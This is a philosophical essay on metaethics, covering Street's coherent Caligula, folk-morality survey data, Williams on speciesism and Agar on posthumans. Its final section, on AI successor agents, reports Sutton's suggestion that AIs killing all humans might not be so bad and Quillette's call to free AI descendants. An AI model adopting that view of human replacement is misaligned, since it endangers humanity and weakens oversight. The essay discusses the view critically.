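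Street's title refers to a character of Parfit's who cares about his future in the usual way, except that he doesn't mind what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Most people think this is irrational, even if his values are coherent.

But the example is less simple than it first seems, because it matters how we fill in the story. Perhaps he begins to care at midnight on Monday, when Tuesday is no longer in the future, and bitterly regrets having booked a painful operation for that day. As *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports, Street pointed out that his earlier and later selves are then in effect at war. We might disapprove of him because he treats his Tuesday self much as a selfish person treats a stranger. If he instead remains indifferent throughout the operation, it is less obvious that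 he is in agony, and so less obvious that he has chosen badly. The post argues for a third interpretation.

The coherent Caligula, who values suffering above all, is a harder case for Street because he makes *other* people suffer. Many philosophers think her verdict on him proves her theory false.

Her theory does not imply that we should let him torture people. Our reasons come from our values, not his. If we care about his victims, we have reason to rescue them and to stop him. His reasons don't cancel ours, and we need not think that his values are as good as ours. A constructivist who thought his values were as good as ours would be committing the equal-validity fallacy.

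A constructivist can add that nobody is much like this Caligula. A real tyrant wants to be admired, is fond of somebody and believes many false things. If he thought clearly, he might find that his own values gave him reason to stop. The coherent Caligula has no conflicting values or false beliefs that could lead him to such a reason. He either welcomes his own torture as eagerly as anyone else's or has an unshakeable preference about who should suffer. Our sense that cruel people are mistaken comes from dealing with human beings, so it may be unreliable when applied to him.

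Realists will say that this omits the main point, which is that even the coherent Caligula fails to see that his victims' pain is a reason to stop. A constructivist might ask what it adds to say so, since it would not persuade him and we are already determined to stop him. This is a poor reply, because if Caligula insisted that 91 was prime, he would be mistaken even if nobody could persuade him otherwise. He is also mistaken about pain if there is a truth about it that doesn't depend on anyone's standpoint, but the example alone can't show that there is.

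### Three verdicts

People who say that Caligula is wrong may mean that his values are bad, that he has reason to change them, or that he has made an error. One of these claims can be true when another is false. If the senate threatened to poison Caligula's wine unless he became kinder, he might have a reason to change his values, but the threat would not make them bad. Someone can also make an error without having bad values. A guard who spares a prisoner only because he mistakes him for a cousin has made an error, though his affection for his cousins may be fine.

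The main positions give different verdicts on the coherent Caligula:

| | His values are bad | He has reason to change them | He has made an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Realism** | Yes, whatever anyone thinks | Usually yes, though some realists deny that morality gives everyone reasons | Yes, if he thinks torture is permissible |
| **Quasi-realism** | Yes, as a moral claim | Yes, if we accept norms against torture that apply to people whatever they want | Yes, in the sense that we reject his moral judgement |
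| **Korsgaard's constructivism** | Yes | Yes | Yes, because he is not really coherent |
| **Street's constructivism** | Yes, from our standpoint | No | No |
| **Harman's relativism** | Yes, by our code | No | No, unless he misunderstands his own code |
| **Yudkowsky's account** | Yes | Not one that would move him | Not if he isn't asking what is right |
| **Error theory** | Not morally bad | Only if it would serve his aims | Yes, if he thinks torture is morally good |

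The error theorist's last verdict is a weaker criticism than it looks, because she thinks we make the same kind of error when we judge that torture is morally bad. MacFarlane's relativists can call Caligula mistaken by their standards, but not by his.

Quasi-realists and realists often use the same words about Caligula, but a quasi-realist who calls him mistaken is judging his values, not explaining how he went wrong. Carlsmith notes that an anti-realist who simply does whatever seems best to him sounds uncomfortably like a slaveholder, and that anti-realists still have to explain what would make anyone's policy wrong. Quasi-realists say that we call a policy wrong when we condemn it. Street looks instead for a conflict between the policy and the agent's own values. A person can discover such a conflict by reflection, but the coherent Caligula has none left to discover.

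Someone who says that our values and Caligula's only differ may therefore be right that Caligula has made no error, and Street, Harman and Yudkowsky would all agree. But in the table, only the error theorist denies that his values are bad, and she doesn't think ours are morally better or equally good. The verdict also affects how we can respond to him. If Caligula has made an error, we can try to show him where, and if he has a reason to change, we can try to make him see it. If neither is true and his values are simply bad, we have no mistake or reason to point out to him, though we may still have good reason to lock him up.

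## What people say about disagreement with distant cultures and aliens

Philosophers have often assumed that ordinary people think like moral realists. Psychologists have been testing this since about 2004, usually by describing two people who disagree about an act and asking whether at least one of them must be wrong. They count "yes" as an objectivist answer, and "no, both could be right" as a relativist one.

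Two early studies, which Sarkissian, Park and colleagues describe in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), seemed to support the philosophers. In one, by Shaun Nichols, John says it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and Fred says it is not. About 78% of participants thought one of them was right and the other wrong, though they could have said there was no fact of the matter. In the other, by Wainryb and colleagues, two children disagree about whether it is okay to hit and kick. All the five- and seven-year-olds and 94% of the nine-year-olds thought only one could be right. The children were as objectivist about this as about whether dropped pencils fall down or shoot up.

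### Which moral claims people treat as objective

In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about facts, morality, social conventions and taste. The students rated how strongly they agreed with each, from 1 to 6, and said whether it was true, false or an opinion. The experimenter then chose some statements on which a student had strong views, said that somebody else disagreed, and asked whether that person was surely mistaken.

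Students scored 3 for objectivism if they called a statement true and the person who disagreed mistaken, and 1 if they called it an opinion and thought neither person need be mistaken. The averages were 2.91 for facts, 2.56 for morality, 2.00 for conventions and 1.34 for taste. In a second experiment, with 76 participants, Goodwin and Darley asked whether there could be a correct answer, instead of asking about truth and opinion. Morality then scored 2.60 and facts 2.70, a difference that was not statistically significant.

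Participants treated some moral statements very differently from others:

| Statement | Mean agreement (first experiment) | Called it true (first experiment) | Said there could be a correct answer (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is bad | 5.8 | 61% | 83% |
| Conscious racial discrimination is wrong | 5.9 | 54% | 79% |
| Giving much of one's income anonymously to charity is good | 5.4 | 36% | 51% |
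| Abortion is permissible, in the case described | 4.1 | 2% | 22% |
| Assisted death is permissible, in the case described | 4.4 | 8% | 17% |
| Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton | 4.9 | 3% | 17% |
| Humans evolved from more primitive primates | 5.3 | 68% | 83% |

In the first experiment, 13 of the 50 students put all the moral statements they rated in the same category. In the second, 9 of the 76 participants gave the same answer about every moral statement. Most participants were therefore neither consistent realists nor consistent relativists.

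The very low figures for abortion and assisted death in the first experiment may partly reflect how people use the word "opinion". We often call a claim an opinion because people argue about it, even if we think one side is right. The question about correct answers avoids this problem. More people gave the objectivist answer to that question, but still only about one in five.

Religion also made a difference. Goodwin and Darley combined the two experiments and found an average of 2.43 among participants who did not base their ethics on a divine being. The average was 2.95 among those who did and also doubted or denied that anything could be right or wrong without God, but this group had only 12 people. In a third experiment, with 247 students, political views were unrelated to objectivism.

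### Firmness and consensus

The more strongly participants agreed with a moral statement, the more objective they took it to be. The correlation was 0.33 in the first experiment and 0.53 in the second. However, the agreement ratings could reflect either certitude or importance, because someone who strongly agrees that robbing a bank is bad may be very sure that it is bad, or may think that it is very bad.

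But participants did not simply confuse strong agreement with objectivity. They agreed more strongly that Sinatra was the better singer than that abortion was permissible, and hardly anyone called either claim true. Goodwin and Darley point out that people can also think a question is objective without having a strong view on the answer. You may have no idea whether Mars is bigger than Venus and still be confident that there is a fact about it.

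People's answers also depend on how many others they think agree with them. Goodwin and Darley (2012), as described in *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025), found an extremely high correlation between perceived consensus on a moral claim and how objective people took the claim to be. Perceived consensus mattered even after allowing for how strongly people agreed with the claim themselves. Participants also gave more objectivist answers when Goodwin and Darley led them to believe that more people agreed. According to Beebe, the same work found that people treat claims that something is wrong as more objective than claims that something is good, which fits the figures for robbery and charity.

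Ayars and Nichols argue in *Rational learners and metaethics* that people use consensus as evidence that a moral claim is universally true. This is reasonable up to a point, since people sometimes agree because they have all noticed the same fact. But nearly everyone prefers the taste of honey to the taste of soap, and we do not conclude that honey would taste better to creatures with different tongues. Someone who says that torture is "objectively" wrong may mean that she is very sure of it, that torture is gravely wrong, or that nobody she knows would disagree. She could mean any of these without believing, as a realist does, that torture would be wrong whatever anyone thought.

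### Sam, the Mamilons and the Pentars

Sarkissian and colleagues suspected that people gave objectivist answers in the earlier studies because they were imagining a disagreement between people like themselves. If one person says January is a winter month and another says it isn't, we assume one of them is wrong until we learn that the second lives in Australia.

To test this, they described two acts to 223 students at Baruch College in New York. Horace kills his youngest child because he finds him extremely unattractive, and Dylan stabs a random passer-by to test a new knife. The students were told that a classmate thought each act was wrong and that someone else thought it was permissible. For about a third of the students, the person who thought it permissible was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For others it was a Mamilon, a member of an isolated Amazonian tribe with a warrior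 culture. The rest read about a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in love or friendship, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong.

The researchers later gave all three cases to 61 students at the College of Charleston. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, repeated the experiment with 615 American adults whom they recruited online. The mean answers were:

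| Participants | Sam | A Mamilon | A Pentar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 223 students in New York, one case each | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 61 students in Charleston, all three cases each | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 615 American adults, one case each | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

In all three samples, people gave less objectivist answers as the judge became more alien. But the older and more varied online sample was more objectivist throughout, and even its answers about the Pentar averaged slightly above the midpoint of 4. Age may be part of the reason. Beebe and Sackris, in *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016), found that younger people treated moral claims as less objective than older people did, so students may not represent everyone else well.

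American students might also think it rude to call people from another culture wrong. Sarkissian and colleagues therefore repeated the study with 151 students at the National University of Singapore and found a weaker version of the same pattern. The identity of the judge explained about 4% of the variation in answers there, compared with 16% in New York. The researchers thought it quite likely that people in some cultures would answer differently.

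Another study of 118 students varied who committed the act as well as who judged it. Half the students read that the killer and the stabber were American, and half read that they were Algerian. Their nationality made little difference overall, but the identity of the judge again made a large difference. If these students were relativists, their view was closer to appraiser relativism, which is based on the judge's standards, than to agent relativism.

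The participants also did not think that everything is relative. Sarkissian and colleagues divided 88 Duke University students into two groups. One group read that a Mamilon and a classmate disagreed about whether a man may rob the Red Cross to pay for a second holiday, and about a similarly selfish act. This group's mean answer was 3.3. The other group read that the two disagreed about whether pasta grows on trees and whether Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter. That group's mean answer was 5.5.

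In the last study, 90 Duke students considered either whether one of the beliefs must be incorrect or whether one of the judges must lack a good reason for his belief. The mean for "incorrect" was 2.9 in the moral cases and 4.7 in the factual cases, while the mean for "no good reason" was 4.4 in the moral cases and 3.0 in the factual cases. The factual answers make sense, because a Mamilon who has never seen anyone make pasta might have good reason to believe something false about it. The moral answers are stranger, since they suggest that the Mamilon may be right about the robbery but has no good reason to think so. Sarkissian and colleagues take the moral answers as evidence that participants were talking about truth. But perhaps some participants meant only that the Mamilon's belief was correct *for him*, meaning that it fit his culture.

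The means also hide much disagreement, as Knobe (2010), one of the researchers, acknowledged. In the New York study, answers typically fell about two points from the mean on a seven-point scale. A mean of 4.4 could come from many people who firmly agreed and nearly as many who firmly disagreed, so it does not imply that most people were undecided.

### What the Pentar understands

Sousa and colleagues confirmed the pattern but doubted that it showed relativism. Participants might have supposed that the Pentar did not understand the stabbing. A Mamilon might have thought it was part of a ritual and that the passer-by had consented. In either case, the two judges would not be disagreeing about the same act.

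The researchers asked participants how much they had assumed the judge understood that the passer-by did not want to be stabbed or, for the killing, that Americans do not like being killed. The mean was 5.7 for the American judge, 4.5 for the Mamilon and 3.4 for the Pentar. People who assumed more understanding gave more objectivist answers. But misunderstanding did not explain all of the gap in those answers between the American and the Pentar, which was 1.5 points and remained about 1.1 after the researchers controlled for two of these assumptions.

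A second experiment, with 244 people, made the injustice explicit. The child was healthy, and the victim of the stabbing was innocent and attacked against his will. Participants could say that only the American who condemned the act was correct, that both judges were, or that there was no truth of the matter. The share who chose the first answer was 82% when the other judge was an American, 74% when a Mamilon and 53% when a Pentar.

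The Pentars in this experiment felt neither pleasure nor pain, so participants might still have doubted that they knew what was bad about being stabbed. A third experiment, with 238 people, compared three kinds of Pentar:

| The Pentar | Only the American is correct | Both are correct | No truth of the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels pain and understands that humans hate being stabbed | 74% | 6% | 19% |
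| Feels no pain but understands this | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Feels no pain and does not understand this | 48% | 34% | 18% |

This is good evidence that misunderstanding produced many of the relativist answers. It is not quite conclusive, because when the Pentar understood, the researchers also had him say that the stabbing was not wrong "even if it causes the innocent person undesirable pain". This may have made his view seem better informed but also worse. More than a quarter of participants still did not say that only the American was correct.

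Sousa and colleagues also asked about acts within Mamilon society. In one case, a father suffocates his healthy child because the child is unattractive, which his people consider permissible. In one version of the experiment, 92% of participants agreed with an outsider who called this wrong regardless of any culture's norms. Only 37% agreed when the child was dying of a contagious disease. The researchers conclude that people treat harmful acts as objectively wrong when they see them as unjust. The 92% figure supports this better than the 37% figure, since someone who thinks killing a dying child is permissible *everywhere* would also disagree with the outsider.

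### Whether participants understand the question

Participants can also misunderstand what the researchers are asking, even when both judges are ordinary Americans. *Misunderstanding Metaethics* (Bush and Moss 2020) re-examines how Goodwin and Darley's participants explained the disagreements. Goodwin and Darley had discarded only 7 of 102 responses because of misinterpretation. On Bush's coding, only about 41% of the explanations attributed the disagreement to a difference in moral values, as the researchers intended, while 44% seemed to attribute it to something else and 15% were unclear. One participant thought that a person who saw nothing wrong with firing into a crowd might be imagining an attempt to protect others from a threat. A realist who interpreted the disagreement this way could say that neither side was mistaken.

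Bush and Moss add that people can confuse relativism with the idea that what is right depends on circumstances. People who aren't relativists can accept that idea too, as Harman's example of drivers in England and France illustrates.

Another fault in the standard question is that some non-realists should also answer that at least one judge must be wrong. An error theorist can say so because she thinks that anyone who calls an act morally wrong is mistaken. A quasi-realist such as Blackburn will also say that Sam is mistaken about Horace, meaning that he rejects Sam's view. The objectivist answer is therefore weak evidence that someone is a realist, even when they understand the question.

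In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) tried to avoid these problems. They explained the difference between moral judgements and claims about the nature of morality, checked that participants had understood it, and offered a wider range of answers. For example, participants could choose whether moral facts were more like discoveries, divine commandments, cultural inventions, individual inventions or illusions. Most participants denied that there were objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that moral truth depended both on their own moral beliefs and on the dominant beliefs in their culture.

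Pölzler and Wright's result is nearly the opposite of what Sousa and colleagues found. This may be partly because Pölzler and Wright asked participants to set aside their own moral views, whereas Sousa and colleagues described a father killing a healthy child. A short lesson may also not be enough to prevent misunderstanding. Bush and Moss report that philosophy students often fail to grasp these distinctions after weeks of teaching, and people who do learn them may no longer think about morality as they did before. Moss recommends interviews, in which a researcher can ask people what they mean.

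These criticisms make it doubtful that any of the percentages measures how many people are realists. They cast less doubt on the finding that people answer differently about robbery than about abortion, though misunderstanding may explain some of that difference too.

### Answers as signs of tolerance

Moss and colleagues suggest that people may say that both sides could be right, or that one side must be wrong, partly because of what the answer signals to others about their willingness to tolerate disagreement. This could explain why people are more objectivist about widely accepted claims, where they can show allies their commitment without offending many opponents.

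In one set of experiments, people thought relativists more tolerant, more empathic and of better moral character than objectivists, but thought objectivists more serious about morality. These impressions varied with whether the relativist or objectivist agreed with them about the moral issue. Participants changed their answers when they had to impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them. But in the last experiment, participants were only told that such a person would evaluate them, and their answers did not change. The experiments therefore show that people's metaethical answers affect their reputation and that people know how to use these answers to make a good impression, but they give little evidence that people do so in ordinary surveys.

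### What surveys can settle

Some arguments in metaethics rely on claims about how ordinary people think, and surveys can test those claims. Pölzler and Wright discuss many realists' argument that we have some reason to be realists because we experience morality as a realm of objective truths and should presume that things are as we experience them. If most people do not experience morality this way, the argument fails. Error theorists such as Mackie also assume that people claim objective truth for their moral judgements, since this is the claim they reject. Contextualists, who say that "wrong" means something like "wrong by my code", need evidence that people use the word that way.

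The surveys are harder to use against Harman. His claim is about whether it would be wrong *of the aliens* to attack us, but in the studies of Sam and the Pentars, the alien only judges what an American has done. The Mamilon father does commit the act, but the outsider condemns the killing, and Harman allows us to call a killing wrong even if the killer had no reason to refrain.

Even a perfect survey would not settle which metaethical view is true. If everyone at Baruch College had said that Sam and his classmate could both be right about Horace, a realist would say that they were all mistaken, as people once were about whether the earth moves. She would still need an argument for realism, but the students' agreement with relativism would not prove her wrong.

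## Whether a human standpoint is a prejudice

People who say that the Pentar is wrong about the stabbing are judging him by human values. Dworkin and Blackburn would answer that people have to judge by some values, and these are the ones they have. But human values usually give human beings a special place. Peter Singer, who popularized the word "speciesism", thinks this is a prejudice like racism. Bernard Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, argues that the comparison is mistaken. The essay began as a lecture in 2002, nearly thirty years after he proposed the relativism of distance.

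### No cosmic point of view

In the Renaissance, nearly everyone thought human beings had a definite importance in the scheme of things. Admirers of human dignity thought this importance was very great. Martin Luther thought human beings were wretched sinners, but he also believed that their condition was one of God's central concerns. Williams suspects that Bertrand Russell, who wrote mournfully about our tiny planet in a pitiless universe, also thought we had a definite importance, but a very small one. If so, Russell confused failing a test with there being no test. The argument runs roughly as follows:

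1. There is no cosmic point of view.
2. Things could have absolute importance only from a cosmic point of view.
3. So nothing has absolute importance, high or low.
4. Human beings are still important from the human point of view.
5. So people who favour human beings need claim only that human beings matter more *to us*.

When we hear that there are people in a burning building, we do all we can to save them before we know anything else about them. According to Williams, we do not imply by doing this that they matter more to the universe than the mice in the walls.

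The second premise is the most doubtful. A realist can think pain is bad whatever anyone believes without supposing that the universe has a point of view about it. Grau (2016) attributes this reply to the bioethicist Julian Savulescu in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Williams would probably have seen such moral facts as another relic of belief in an enchanted world. But Grau points out that even if some reasons apply to us whatever we want, Savulescu would not win the argument, because one of them might be a reason for humans to care about humanity.

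The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* observe that people who deny that humans matter more can also speak from a human point of view, so they don't need a cosmic one either. Someone can refuse to eat pigs without thinking that pigs matter from a cosmic point of view. The absence of a cosmic point of view therefore refutes one objection to favouring humans, but gives us no reason to favour them.

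### The comparison with racism

A racist could also say that white people matter more *to him*, without claiming that they matter more to the cosmos. Williams replies that racists have rarely said only this. Either they discriminated without giving reasons or, when pressed for them, they made false claims about the intelligence or character of black people. By contrast, we openly treat "it's a human being" as a reason, and we don't seem to rely on further reasons. We might mention that humans have language, literature and technology, but it is hard to see what these have to do with whether we may use insecticides. Insects are also amazing, and only a cosmic judge could rule that our achievements are simply better than theirs.

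Savulescu objects that a racist could treat race as a basic reason in the same way. Grau answers that Williams was describing how racism has actually worked, not how it might have worked. But then this difference is a weak defence of favouring humans, because a racist who gave up his false claims and said only "he's one of us" would be no less prejudiced. Williams himself admits that the difference does not show that favouring humans isn't a prejudice.

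He relies more on another difference, which is that women and people of colour can speak for themselves and ask a white man to justify what he does, while other animals can't. A white man who thinks the only question about women or people of colour is how "we" should treat "them" is therefore already prejudiced, but with other animals that is the only question. This difference explains why racism involves a special kind of insult, but it doesn't show that we treat animals fairly, since someone can suffer an injustice without being able to complain about it.

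Singer would ask whether each individual has properties such as self-awareness and rationality, rather than whether it is a human being. Williams asks why these properties should matter if being human does not. If they matter because we value them, we value being human too. If they matter because a world containing them is simply better, Singer seems to need the cosmic point of view after all. The teaching notes suggest the reply that someone who values culture can apply the same standard to other species and think more highly of animals that have culture than of those that don't, while "it's one of us" gives no basis for comparing other species in this way.

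Singer is a utilitarian, however, and thinks that self-awareness matters mainly because it affects how much a creature can suffer or enjoy. Many utilitarians imagine an ideal observer who feels everyone's suffering equally, and think we should try to correct our sympathies to match his. Williams thinks they have not imagined what this would be like, because anyone who felt all the suffering on earth, even for a few seconds, would want to destroy the planet to end it. Singer and Savulescu object that Williams forgets the happiness that the observer would also feel. Grau replies that the happiness would be little comfort to anyone like us in such torment. Grau may be right, but this shows only that nobody could bear to be the observer. A doctor can believe that two patients' pain matters equally without feeling it.

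### Two visits from space

Things would be different if we met creatures who could argue with us. If they simply wanted to kill us, as in most science fiction films, Williams thinks we would defend ourselves without debating their rights. He imagines two harder cases.

The first visitors are benevolent, but their faces seem to be seething with worms, and they want to live very close to us. We might tell ourselves that disgust is not a moral matter and try to get used to them. But suppose they aim, without any aggression, to make the whole world more disgusting to us. Even if they harm no one in the usual sense, it seems that we could have a serious objection.

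The second visitors are fairly good-looking and very reasonable. They have run peaceful societies for much longer than we have and learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to conflict. So they propose to remove our prejudices painlessly, along with some of our cultural peculiarities.

Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters, with utilitarians probably among the collaborators. The resisters would campaign under slogans such as "Defend humanity", and he compares them to Basque separatists. Although "Basque" is not an ethical concept, loyalty to one's people is, and so is loyalty to one's species. He thinks we already rely on loyalty to our species whenever we give someone special consideration because she is human. We never need to mention it, because no other species we know can appeal to a loyalty of its own.

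This loyalty gives the resisters an ethical reason, but it does not guarantee that they are right. Williams accepts that people can argue about the merits of any such loyalty, and that group loyalties have often led to lies and violence. He also says that critics of speciesism are often right about particular ways we treat animals.

Some philosophers think that the correct moral principles are those which all rational agents could share. Williams points out that even these principles might not settle how we and the visitors should live together. The best we could do might be to agree to live apart and not attack each other. If we did have to live together, the shared principles might not allow us to keep our prejudices, and then the collaborators would be right. But the visitors might conclude, after carefully studying our history, that things would never improve here until they had removed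 *us*. Williams doesn't see how the collaborators could be sure that their reluctance to agree was not just another human prejudice. He thinks "Which side are you on?" would be the only question left to ask.

The collaborators can say more than Williams allows. The visitors presumably don't want anyone to kill them or alter their minds without permission. A rule against doing these things to any thinking creature would protect us without mentioning our species, and it would forbid both our removal and the second visitors' plan. Utilitarians have a harder problem, because they would have to accept our removal if it had the best results. Savulescu says self-interest could justify resistance even then, but as Grau objects, this leaves open whether resistance would be *morally* justified.

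A case in which the visitors asked permission would better test loyalty to our species. Suppose they explained their plan, everyone freely accepted, and the result was a peaceful world without any distinctively human customs. A resister might still think something had been lost, but her reason could not be that the visitors had violated anyone's rights.

### Loyalty and its critics

Grau quotes Singer's reply to Williams's question: "I'm on the side that does what is right". Singer compares loyalty to one's species with loyalty to a tribe, and thinks we should resist both. If a fair-minded and well-informed judge found that removing humans was the only way to prevent much greater injustice and misery, Singer would accept the decision, though he finds the idea far-fetched. Williams could ask by whose values the decision would be right. But people sometimes have to answer as Singer does. A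 soldier who refuses to massacre villagers may hear Williams's question from his comrades, and it should not change his mind.

Jeff McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, agrees that some relationships give us special reasons, so that a parent may do more for her own child than for a stranger's. But he thinks belonging to the same species is more like belonging to the same race. It is not a close personal relationship and, unlike belonging to a culture, it does not depend on shared values. He also doubts that loyalty to our species does more good than harm. It helps a small number of people whose mental abilities are no greater than some animals', but encourages us to treat enormous numbers of animals as mere means to our ends.

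Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, defends Williams's essay against Singer and McMahan, who she thinks have misunderstood it, and connects it with his wider criticisms of moral theory. In earlier work, which McMahan discusses, she argued that our idea of a human being is more than biological. She thinks our shared mysterious origin and uncertain fate bind us even to people who cannot speak or understand us. For example, we do not eat our dead. This practice does not depend on whether a corpse has any intelligence, and most people would keep to it even if they learned that the meat was healthy.

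Savulescu offers a case that seems to count against Williams but fits Diamond's idea well. He imagines us discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. He thinks we would hardly care, and concludes that species does not matter to us. Grau answers that we would still think of them all as human beings, in the ordinary sense of the word.

McMahan replies that if a shared life is what matters, some animals share ours more fully than some humans do. The philosopher George Pitcher wrote a memoir about two dogs whom he and his partner loved almost like children. The dogs knew their friends, kept them company and died, and nobody could have been as close to an infant born without most of its brain. Mulhall, another philosopher whom McMahan criticises, says that such infants are still our fellow creatures because they suffered a misfortune that could have happened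 to us. McMahan objects that if sharing our life is what matters, the reason someone can't share it shouldn't matter.

This is a good objection to the view that *only* humans can be our fellow creatures, but loyalty to humans need not exclude anyone else. According to *Slandering Speciesism*, people have thought that being human is enough for someone to have our moral status, but nobody has thought it necessary. We can easily imagine the aliens in the *Star Wars* cantina as our moral equals.

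Grau concludes that the two sides have different philosophical sensibilities. Singer and McMahan are willing to revise common moral attitudes when a theory requires it, while Williams and Diamond trust those attitudes more than the theory. Grau doubts that argument will ever settle the matter. He recognises that this diagnosis already favours Williams, since Singer would say that one side has made a mistake.

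### What an outsider has to respect

Suppose one of the visitors can save either a human or an equally intelligent member of some third species. We tell him that humans matter more to us. This gives him no reason to think that humans matter more, and it does not seem to give him a duty to save the human first. McMahan makes a similar point about Martians. If ties between humans give special reasons, they give them only to humans. Martians would have at most an indirect reason to give special treatment to humans whose minds are no more developed than an animal's, because they ought to respect the rest of us, who care about those humans. Similarly, we have a reason to be kind to a neighbour's cat for the neighbour's sake.

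An indirect reason can be strong, but an outsider has one only if they already have a reason to care about us. The benevolent visitors do, so if they know that we find their plans for the world unbearable, they ought to count that against the plans, even if they can't imagine what we find disgusting. They might, for example, leave us half the planet. Harman's visitors from space have no concern for us, so on his view it would be useless to tell them what matters to us.

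The visitors can also say that their species matters more to them. If we think loyalty justifies us in favouring humans, we can hardly complain when they favour their own kind. But that doesn't entitle them to do whatever they like to us. A mother may save her own child from a fire before she saves yours, but she may not kill your child to get a kidney for hers. Loyalty to a species seems to have similar limits, and if it does, we have to observe them too. This is awkward for people who want to use such loyalty to defend factory farming, which harms animals rather than merely putting them second in an emergency.

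### Agar's species-relativism

Nicholas Agar appeals to the human point of view to argue against changing ourselves. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he opposes radical enhancement, which would raise human abilities far above their present limits and might turn people into posthumans. According to his species-relativism, members of one species may be right to value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) reconstructs his argument roughly like this:

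1. Humans should do what promotes or honours their values, and should not do what fails to.
2. Experiences that one species is right to value may lack value for another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings who are not human.
4. So it may create beings whose experiences and ways of living lack value for humans.
5. So humans should not pursue radical enhancement.

The blog added the first premise. Agar moves from what enhancement *may* do to what we should not do by relying on a precautionary principle, which requires supporters of enhancement to show that the bad outcome can be avoided. The blog objects that he needs to say more about how bad and how likely the outcome would have to be.

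Agar's examples make the second premise plausible. *From Humanity to Posthumanity* (Falao 2016) retells one about Johnny, a ten-year-old who loves model aeroplanes and a girl who loves them too. When he grows up, he will probably lose interest in both. Agar thinks a similar leap in intelligence would cut adults off from the people and projects they care about. Many people enjoy watching human runners although cars are faster, and they find Garry Kasparov more interesting than chess computers. Agar thinks this is because we can imagine being Kasparov, and he doubts posthumans could enjoy such things as we do.

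Mark Walker asked Agar whether, by the same reasoning, children should take a pill that would stop their development at age ten. Agar answered that children know from early on that childhood is a stage on the way to something else, whereas adults don't see adulthood that way. But this may only be because adults have never had a further stage to grow into. Children who grew up among posthumans might see adulthood as a stage too. Falao's main objection is that Agar argues in a circle, because being human does not by itself oblige anyone to stay human.

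Agar admits to what he calls existential prejudice against posthumans, but thinks it is harmless because, unlike ordinary prejudice, it hurts no one who exists. This is not enough to excuse him. A government that tried to prevent the birth of any more children of a certain race could not defend itself by saying that the children did not exist yet. Agar needs to show that there is something wrong with creating posthumans, which is what species-relativism is supposed to do.

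Taken literally, the claim seems to be about what is good *for* the members of each species. A realist can accept this, since it does not make moral truth depend on who is judging. A posthuman could agree that watching races is good for humans, even if they bored him.

But Agar also wants to conclude that posthuman lives are *inferior* to ours, and this does not follow. Living under water is good for trout, and their lives are not inferior just because it would be bad for cats. The literal claim might give each of us a selfish reason to stay human, since anyone who became posthuman could lose much of what is good for her now. But she might also gain things that are good for posthumans, and Agar would have to explain why we should judge the change only by what was good for her as a human.

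If Agar means that posthuman lives are worse by human values, posthumans might rank them the opposite way by their own, though he need not say that both rankings are correct. The blog asks why we should not simply switch to another perspective if posthuman lives have value from it. Agar could answer that we have to use our current values to decide whether to switch. But many people value knowledge, intelligence and long life, so those values might give them reason to become posthuman.

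## Assessing a future that successor agents value

Agar imagines people turning into posthumans, but agents of another kind could also take our place. A successor agent is a biological or artificial agent that takes over from humans in shaping the future.

Suppose that a thousand years from now there are no humans. They died out peacefully, having fewer and fewer children, and left their affairs to artificial agents called the Keepers. The Keepers are content and enjoy their work, which is mostly engineering and astronomy. They keep their promises and share what they have, so they have never fought a war. But they see no worth in friendship or art. A Keeper helps whoever needs help and doesn't care whom it works beside, much as a carpenter doesn't care which of two identical hammers she picks up. The Keepers have preserved all our novels and can explain why people loved them, but none of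 them has ever read one for pleasure.

If asked whether this future is good, many people would reply, "Who are we to say?" They might mean that we can't understand the Keepers' lives, that no standard applies to them, or that we have no authority to judge them.

### Three ways to fail

Showing that we can't understand the Keepers requires an argument about the limits of human minds. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that we would find it difficult to give sensible instructions to an AI far more intelligent than we are, whether or not it wanted to follow them. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, has described an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. If we refuse every such proposal, we may permanently give up a great many good things, but accepting them requires us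 to trust the AI.

We know that the Keepers have no friends, but we could still misread what that means. One reply to an essay by Christiano imagines that cavemen would see us not hunting and conclude that we were starving, because they wouldn't know about farms and shops. Perhaps the Keepers have something that does for them what friendship does for us.

The future might be good or bad even if we could never find out which, just as a medicine may work whether or not the patient understands it. Realists, relativists and expressivists can all accept this. Our ignorance is also no reason to judge the future favourably. A comment on *Imperfect alignment to servitude isn't inherently lethal* warns that people who set out to create a civilisation of alien AIs could excuse any failure by saying that aliens are supposed to be strange.

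Anyone who claims that no standard applies to the Keepers needs an argument about value. We can ask whether the Keepers' future is good for those who live in it, or whether we have reason to bring it about, even if things are good only as members of a kind, as Geach argued, and perhaps we have no idea what makes a good Keeper. Bernard Williams once thought it inappropriate to call an outlook just or unjust if nobody could adopt it, and perhaps no human could live as a Keeper. But people deciding whether to build the Keepers have a real choice. To show that *nothing* can count for or against building them, one would need something like error theory.

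The claim about authority is usually moral. Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) urges us to free our artificial descendants to choose what they will become. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes the AI researcher Richard Sutton asking whether it would be so bad even if AIs killed us all. Sutton finds it arrogant to think that our form of life should last forever.

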